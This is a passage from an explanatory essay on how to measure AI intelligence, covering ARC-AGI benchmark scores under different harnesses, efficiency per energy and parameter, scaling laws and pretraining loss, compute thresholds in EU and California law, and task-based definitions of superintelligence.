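| Quick learner | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Table of answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The table gets a fifth of the quick learner's result because its programmers supplied the entire solution in advance.

Chollet's full formula, like the Legg-Hutter score, can't be calculated exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure information. It also leaves out computing power, time and energy, though Chollet mentioned that researchers might want to include these kinds of efficiency. A system that learns from very few examples could therefore score well even if it took a year to process each one.

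### Puzzles with few examples

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to apply this idea without calculating the formula. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The tasks require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which nearly everyone learns in early childhood. Every test-taker also gets the same few examples. Because prior knowledge and experience are roughly equal, differences in score should mostly reflect how efficiently a system learns. A stored table of answers doesn't help, because each puzzle has its own rule and the organizers keep the test puzzles private.

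Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the organizers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Every task is therefore solvable by some people, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. *Results*, a page from the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 (November 2026) at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the best models can no longer differ much in their scores on either test.

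### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and must work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depends on the number of actions because this shows how much experience of the game a system needed, which is what Chollet's definition counts. Computing cost shows how much machinery the system used. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

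Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. A system that tries moves at random loses most of its score, and harder levels count for more than the opening ones, which serve as a tutorial.

An ordinary person would score below 100%, because half of the people who finish a level need more actions than the median, and others never finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%.

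### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In spring 2026, the best models could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to summarize long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each (costs to the nearest $100):

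| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

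Preserving Astra's reasoning made more difference than raising its reasoning effort. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning, at the lowest effort setting than with the standard harness at the highest. The adapter was also cheaper, and on games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens. Higher effort settings usually lowered the cost too, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

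With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The best models tend either to fail to learn how a game works or, once they learn it, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, since even an AI system that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person.

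Astra's notes help explain its efficiency. For each game, it invented a compact notation that could record the position of every moving part and the remaining sequence of moves in a short line.

### Whether the memory belongs to the system

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Preserving the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

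According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses standard settings, without company-specific features, to make comparisons between models fair. It now publishes both kinds of result. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

The Provider Adapter is the fairer choice for comparing Astra with people, because nobody made the human players forget their plans after each move, and a person's memory is part of what the test measures. The preserved reasoning contains only what Astra saw and worked out while playing, unlike Block's table, which programmers filled before the test. It therefore doesn't add to the prior knowledge or experience in Chollet's formula. It does use storage and computing power, but the formula doesn't include those.

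Other aids give the model more help. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote programs to find a way through a maze and predict where guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. Zeng and colleagues' harness tells models to write each game's rules as a program and test it against the record of play. The researchers supplied this strategy, so they should get some of the credit for the 99% score on the public games. They also ran a stronger model on any game where the first model scored below 80, and kept the higher score.

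The choice of harness can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. In December 2026 Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported newer results, to which the table adds Claude Fable 5.2's higher score from ARC Prize's list:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
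| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable when each model keeps its reasoning, but behind when they have to rely on notes. The standard harness seems to reward skill at writing notes to oneself, which is useful but different from learning a game quickly.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that range because they have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The foundation warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

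### Choosing experiments

Like the AGI score, ARC-AGI-3 scores are capped at 100%, so they can't measure how far a system is above the human baseline. Comparing the resources two researchers need to reach the same result has no such ceiling. In AI research, the resource could be the computing power used in experiments.

*TastyBench*, a project to measure language models' research taste, describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware. It distinguishes choosing a worthwhile problem from choosing a good way to approach it.

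Testers could give an AI model and several human experts the same research problems. Everyone would design experiments, and one coding agent would carry them all out, so programming skill wouldn't affect the result. If the model made as much progress as the best expert with half the computing power, it would be twice as efficient. Because the testers supply the problems, the test would mainly measure how well the model works on a problem, not whether it can find a worthwhile one.

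A factor of two has a clear meaning on this measure, unlike a doubled IQ or benchmark score, and the factor can keep growing after models surpass the best human. Researchers could also compare a new model with an older one instead of a person. But the measure counts only the computing power used for experiments, so a model that thought for a very long time before choosing each experiment could look efficient while using more computing power overall. Results from one field are also weak evidence of the breadth that AGI and ASI require.

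### Energy and parameters

Researchers can also divide a score by something physical. The competition version of ARC-AGI-2 makes this fairly easy, because it limits every entry to the same hardware and time. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87% on the public leaderboard using four of Nvidia's L4 chips for up to twelve hours. Each chip draws at most 72 watts, and a full run covers 240 puzzles:

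- energy: 4 × 72 watts × 12 hours ≈ 3.5 kilowatt-hours
- puzzles solved, if the score holds for all of them: 0.87 × 240 ≈ 209
- result: about 60 puzzles per kilowatt-hour

A brain that uses 20 watts can run for 50 hours on one kilowatt-hour. A person therefore solves more puzzles than the chips on the same energy if they solve at least one every 50 minutes. If we count the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, the limit drops to 10 minutes per puzzle. The figure for the chips likewise leaves out the rest of the computer, its cooling and the energy used to train the model.

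ARC Prize made a similar comparison for ARC-AGI-3. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the energy a player's brain uses on one game costs about 0.067 cents. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would pay for the brain energy of about 28 million attempts. However, this compares the price of electricity with the price of a commercial service, which also has to cover chips, staff and profit. ARC Prize paid the human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, and at that rate $18,817 would have paid for about 1,500 attempts.

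Performance per parameter favours small, specialized systems. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Frieder started from a language model with 176 billion:

| System | Score | Parameters | Points per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 35.7% | 0.076 billion | 470 |
| Frieder's system | 87.2% | 176 billion | 0.5 |

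The small model is almost a thousand times as efficient by this measure but fails at nearly two-thirds of the puzzles. Much of the larger model's size goes to language, programming and general knowledge, which the puzzles don't fully test. Parameters also vary in how much memory they take up. To fit the model on the competition's chips, Frieder removed parts of it and stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits instead of the usual sixteen. At three bits each, 176 billion parameters would take up 66 gigabytes instead of 352, so counting bytes is more informative than counting parameters.

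### Training and evolution as experience

Astra may need fewer moves than a person to learn a new game, but it has had far more preparation. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves within the game, so its scores don't account for this preparation.

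Chollet's definition of intelligence takes a system's prior knowledge into account. His tests are meant to make knowledge beyond the core irrelevant by using unfamiliar tasks that can be solved with core knowledge alone. Wider knowledge probably still helps, which would undermine this approach. A model that has read thousands of programs and descriptions of games has a better idea of which rules to try first. Developers can also let a system practise on similar tasks. Two of Frieder's best submissions used weights adjusted by reinforcement learning, though not on the test games.

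Some researchers remove the advantage by starting without a pretrained model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, while pretrained models now score above 90% on both. The 76-million-parameter model has since narrowed the gap with pretrained models, so pretraining doesn't explain all of the progress.

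People also start with inherited knowledge, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. If every ancestor's experience counts, a child's learning looks much less efficient. Chollet's definition can limit this effect because it counts the knowledge a system starts with, regardless of how much experience produced it. The human genome has about three billion letters, at two bits each, so it can pass on at most about 750 megabytes. A language model with a trillion parameters starts a new task with 2,000 gigabytes. But an adult also brings decades of learning to the test, and nobody knows how much of all this information helps with a particular puzzle.

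Whether to count training depends on the purpose of the comparison. A test of how quickly a finished system can pick up a new job can leave training out, just as an employer ignores the cost of an applicant's schooling. But a comparison of the learning method itself with the brain's has to include training, and by that measure language models still look very inefficient.

### Expensive answers to hard problems

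Measuring intelligence as performance divided by cost would rank very cheap systems highest even if they could do very little. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network. It solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, so a dollar buys almost 29,000 attempts and about 3,800 solutions. No large language model comes close to that many solutions per dollar, but AlexNot's low price doesn't help someone who needs an answer to one of the 87% of puzzles it fails.

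Price is also a poor basis for measuring intelligence because it can change while the system stays the same. When a company halves the price of a model, the model's score per dollar doubles. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matches GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Dividing score by cost would rate Sol almost seven times as intelligent as Astra.

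Chollet's formula partly answers this objection, since it multiplies skill by difficulty. Another solution is to keep performance and cost separate. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* treats efficiency as part of true intelligence but plots each system's score against its cost instead of dividing one by the other. Artificial Analysis also plots performance against cost and picks out the systems on the "Pareto frontier", meaning those that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The frontier can include both a cheap, weak system and an expensive, strong one.

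Comparing two systems is easy when one is both better and faster. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. When one system scores higher and the other is cheaper, readers of the chart have to decide how much the higher score is worth. A competition can settle this in advance by setting a budget, as ARC Prize does for its contestants, but a different budget might produce a different winner.

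If a system uses a lot of resources to solve a problem no other system can solve, that does not make it less intelligent, because there is no more efficient solution to compare it with. Its resource use would count against it only if trying every possibility, or looking up a stored answer, could have produced the same result with the same resources.

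## Whether more memory and speed bring more ability

To some extent, people with more memory and speed do better on intelligence tests, and AI systems improve as developers add computing power. We would expect both if memory and speed make a mind capable, but the links are too loose to measure ability by these resources alone.

### Memory, speed and brain size in people

Several meta-analyses pool studies of how memory, speed and brain volume relate to intelligence in people. *Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) combined 86 samples. *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies of more than 50,000 people, with tasks such as pressing a button as soon as a light came on. *Meta-Analysis of Associations Between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) pooled 88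 studies of more than 8,000 people.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variation in intelligence | Average IQ gain per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.48 | 23% | 7 points |
| Speed | 0.24 | 6% | 4 points |
| Brain volume | 0.24 | 6% | 4 points |

The share of variation is the square of the correlation, and the last column is the correlation times 15. Someone with a larger brain than 84% of people would therefore score about 104 on average, but many people with smaller brains would score higher.

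The correlation between working memory and intelligence is disputed. In a reply to Ackerman published the same year, Oberauer and colleagues argued that better statistics would raise it to about 0.85. Part of the correlation may arise because many intelligence tests include memory questions.

A correlation also leaves open whether extra memory would make anyone more intelligent. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) pooled 87 publications on memory training. People got better at memory tasks like the ones they had practised, but there was no convincing gain in reasoning. Perhaps the training taught them tricks without increasing their memory capacity, in which case nobody has yet tested whether more memory improves reasoning.

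The human evidence also covers only a narrow range. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average, so we can't use the correlation to predict what a mind with a thousand times the memory would be like. AI is the better test because developers have varied its computing power by factors of millions.

### What training compute buys

Much of the early evidence came from scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model improves as it grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. They found that loss falls smoothly as training compute C rises:

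loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Genewein and colleagues call such scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple versions sometimes break down.

More memory did not always help. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared two models trained with similar amounts of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla had only 70 billion, but Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on the exam benchmark MMLU, against 60% for Gopher. Developers had been making models too large for the compute they had and training them on too little text.

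Since then, developers have increased compute in several ways at once. Genewein and colleagues' estimate of tenfold yearly growth combines factors of 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from investment and 3 from better algorithms, which multiply to about 11. They call the product *effective compute* because a better algorithm has the same effect as more hardware.

Over roughly the same period, the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. So a tenfold increase in effective compute has gone with a gain of about 14 points. Whether that is a large gain depends on how much ability a point represents. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability grows in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. The ECI can't settle this question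 because it lacks evenly spaced units.

Some economists assume in their forecasts that more computing power lets AI do more tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, uses the amount of compute available for training and running AI to calculate the share of work tasks that AI can automate. It leaves out the supply and quality of data. It also treats all algorithmic progress as a single multiplier, which the paper lists as a limitation.

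### Equal loss, unequal ability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5. His paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. He wants companies to compare their progress by this loss, which measures prediction error in the first and longest stage of training.

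His figures are for log-perplexity, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase. If the logarithm is natural, a value of 0.99 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
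| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Small drops in loss have apparently come with large gains in ability, and the loss has begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, the loss would go from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range in five or six months, rather than the roughly three years it would take at the older rate.

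The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the pace changed because OpenAI fixed a problem that had stopped it from scaling up this stage of training for two years. It could then apply two years of ordinary research at once and use chips it already had, which would explain the change without a sudden leap in AI research.

Loss doesn't determine what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

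In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much improvement happens outside the first stage, using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

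OpenAI's loss and the ECI show the opposite mismatch. In 2026 the loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, but the ECI did not. METR's hypothesis for the gap is that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The hypothesis appeared in a note that had less review than METR's usual research.

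This counts against treating one stage of training as a measure of the whole process, but not against compute itself, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of it.

### When more thinking stops helping

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they reply. Pachocki notes that this leaves their loss unchanged, but it can greatly improve their answers. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI scores began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, at about the time these models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning.

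The benefit of more memory and speed depends on having a way to recognize a good answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one model solved 15.9% of a set of real programming problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, because automatic tests could identify the attempts that worked.

On mathematics problems without such a check, a small model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% with 100 attempts at each problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But someone still had to choose which answer to submit. With the usual ways of choosing, such as taking the most common answer, using a hundred times as much compute raised the score only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

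Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant numbers. Claude models got more of these questions wrong as they reasoned for longer, because the extra details distracted them. Those models are now old, and newer ones may not make the same mistake, but the experiment shows that longer reasoning doesn't help every system on every task.

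Comparing different models' ability by how much they write is not much use either. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on an index of ability, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon produced 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall speed-up in AI research from the use of AI, although AI was automating some parts of the work. The company also keeps its own capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon then scored above the trend. The company credited this to more compute and organizational investment. This partly supports the resource view, but both inputs grew together, so we can't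 tell what the compute would have achieved on its own.

Better research, rather than more memory and speed, may explain why Anthropic's models have been improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that the models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI systems doing AI research probably account for most of the acceleration.

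The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts this. OpenAI's rate of progress had already doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and its AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic had no such jump that year, so its single doubling in late 2025 could be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, an expensive new way to use compute that Anthropic learned a year later.

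Better data also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Compared with 2019, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 12, and the 2025 methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 per year.

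This is well below the threefold gain that Genewein and colleagues use and the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate. The experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and some improvements may help only in larger models. But even at the lowest figure, a fixed amount of compute produces more ability every year.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have nevertheless used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. In the EU, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train normally has to assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year.

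Compute is chosen mainly for practical reasons. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so the EU can require it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. An official can check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. A benchmark can only test a model that already exists, and the developer may have prepared the model for the test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter for picking out models worth a closer look, but they don't think it should be the only basis for deciding what a developer has to do.

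Critics reply that a fixed compute threshold misses more capable systems as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes about 4 × 10^23 three years later. If it grows sixfold each year, the same ability takes only 4.6 × 10^22. California's higher threshold has the same problem. With threefold yearly gains, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would fall below the EU's lower threshold after about two years.

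Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. A training threshold also doesn't limit how long the finished model can reason or how many copies can run. Developers can also train a small model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation, which gives the small model some of the benefit of the large model's training without repeating it. Lawmakers anticipated part of this. The EU counts compute spent on generating training data and on later fine-tuning, and California counts compute spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

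Updating the number is harder than it sounds, because the right direction depends on its purpose. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. A law meant to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise its threshold at that rate, while a law meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability would have to lower it threefold a year. After three years the two thresholds would differ by a factor of

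4^3 × 3^3 = 64 × 27 = 1,728

The EU Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold, for example when algorithms improve. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

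Pachocki's loss figures are a possible replacement. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better guide than compute, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would still apply to a model that reached the same quality with a tenth of the operations. But a company that hit the limit could put more into reinforcement learning instead, and Ivanov estimates that freezing the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would also have to agree on the text used to measure loss, since OpenAI's figures come from its own private code.

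### Moravec's forecast

In 1998 Hans Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the computing power of a human brain in the 2020s. He estimated that power at 10^14 instructions per second, and by that estimate the speed arrived on time. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100, a chip costing about $10,000, could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Two years later Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, at about $1,600, with a peak speed of roughly 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

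The memory was not available by the date Moravec predicted. He thought a brain needed 10^14 bytes, and the card has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of that. Hard disks with enough space cost a few thousand dollars, but they are far too slow. A typical 20-terabyte disk takes most of a day to read once, while Moravec's machine was supposed to read its entire memory in a second.

His forecast was even less accurate about where the ability would come from. Reaching the right speed did not make cheap machines intelligent, because companies first had to train models in data centres, on thousands of chips at once. An owner of one RTX 4090 could not have repeated that work, since training with 10^25 FLOP would take about 4,000 years at the card's peak speed. Moravec had also expected robots to progress from the level of a lizard to that of a mouse and then a monkey, with humanlike reasoning last, around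 2040. Instead, chatbots were writing essays and computer programs in 2022, when most household robots could do little more than vacuum a floor.

The same card has also become more useful without any change to its hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to run an open-weight model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, or about 81-fold over four years. The card can now run models whose abilities would have required far more compute than it has when it was new. Measuring its intelligence in bytes and FLOP/s would miss this improvement.

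### Findings that would favour each side

The cleanest test would keep the data and the training method the same and vary only the compute. If a developer used a hundred times the usual amount and the model improved on nearly every kind of task, including ones it had never practised, that would be strong evidence for measuring AI by memory and speed. If it improved mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answers, memory and speed would seem to bring some abilities but not others. Long-term memory would be a good ability to track. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new experiences, and if larger models of the same design still scored zero, the ability would have to come from a different design.

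A slowdown in chip supply would also help separate the effects of compute, data and methods, which have mostly improved together until now. If the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year while compute stayed constant, that would mean better methods had produced most of the recent progress. If it flattened within a year or two, Moravec would have been largely right that hardware determines the rate of progress.

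## Whether people can name and grade the tasks of a superintelligence

People can name most of the tasks a human-level system would do, but they may be unable to think of every task that matters for a superintelligence, as Mogi warned. Even a complete list might not be enough, because every strong system might pass all the tests on it, and some answers might be too hard for anyone to judge.

### Definitions of ASI by task

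In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* recounts. In 1998 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and gave social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity as examples. Genewein and colleagues have the most demanding definition of the three, because their ASI has to outperform a group the size of a research field or a large corporation.

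| Definition | Range of tasks | Whom the system has to beat | Speed required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | All intellectual activities | Any one person | Not stated |
| Bostrom (1998) | Practically every field | The best human brains | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, working ten years on one problem with 2010 technology | About ten times as fast as the experts, or faster |

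These definitions describe the range of tasks in terms of what people already do, without listing them, which makes the problem of unknown tasks smaller. A system can qualify by doing human work far better than people, whatever else it can do. But two qualifying systems might differ enormously in their other abilities, and the definitions provide no way to distinguish them.

Good did single out one task, designing machines. Since this is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines that were better than itself, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. People can easily name this task, but to grade it they need a separate way to tell which machine is better.

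Bostrom explicitly ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but he did not consider them intellects, and he argued that they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This objection is largely about speed, which his definition doesn't mention.

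Genewein and colleagues define their threshold by tasks, but they explicitly include speed, which is part of the resource measure. A system that needed the full ten years to produce a better answer than the experts would not meet their definition, even though the Legg-Hutter score, which they use to explain what they mean by intelligence, does not account for time.

Nobody can run their comparison. With 30,000 experts working 2,000 hours a year, at the $300 an hour used earlier to price METR's long tasks, a single trial would cost

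30,000 × 10 × 2,000 × $300 = $180 billion

The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010.

Famous open problems come closest to a trial comparing people with AI in which the people have already made their attempts. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). However, the mathematicians who had failed never worked as one coordinated team, and a person helped find the proof.

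### Tasks nobody has thought of

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure the program won't reach out and knock the board over. The rules of chess limit what can happen, so people know the full range of results even when they can't foresee the methods. In the wider world, people may have missed some possibilities altogether.

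One way to test a system on tasks that people can't name is to specify a result and leave the method open. Nobody in 1900 could have listed software debugging as a task, but a harbour master could have asked for accurate tide tables at a tenth of the usual cost. A system that invented the computer to meet that request would have shown that it could program, even though nobody knew to test for programming. Specifying results doesn't help with goals that people have never had. The Legg-Hutter score covers those too by averaging over every computable task, but nobody can calculate it exactly.

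People might also recognize intelligence in a machine without knowing what it is for. *Vingean uncertainty* describes someone finding a huge alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the pipes have to keep their shape and the cables carry power efficiently. This reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, in which Mogi placed his hope. It can provide evidence that a capable designer built the machine, but it gives no score for ranking two such machines.

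### Predicting the result without the moves

Vernor Vinge ran into the problem of imagining a greater intelligence when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vingean uncertainty is the state of someone thinking about an agent smarter than themselves. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and an observer could be much surer of the result than of the next move.

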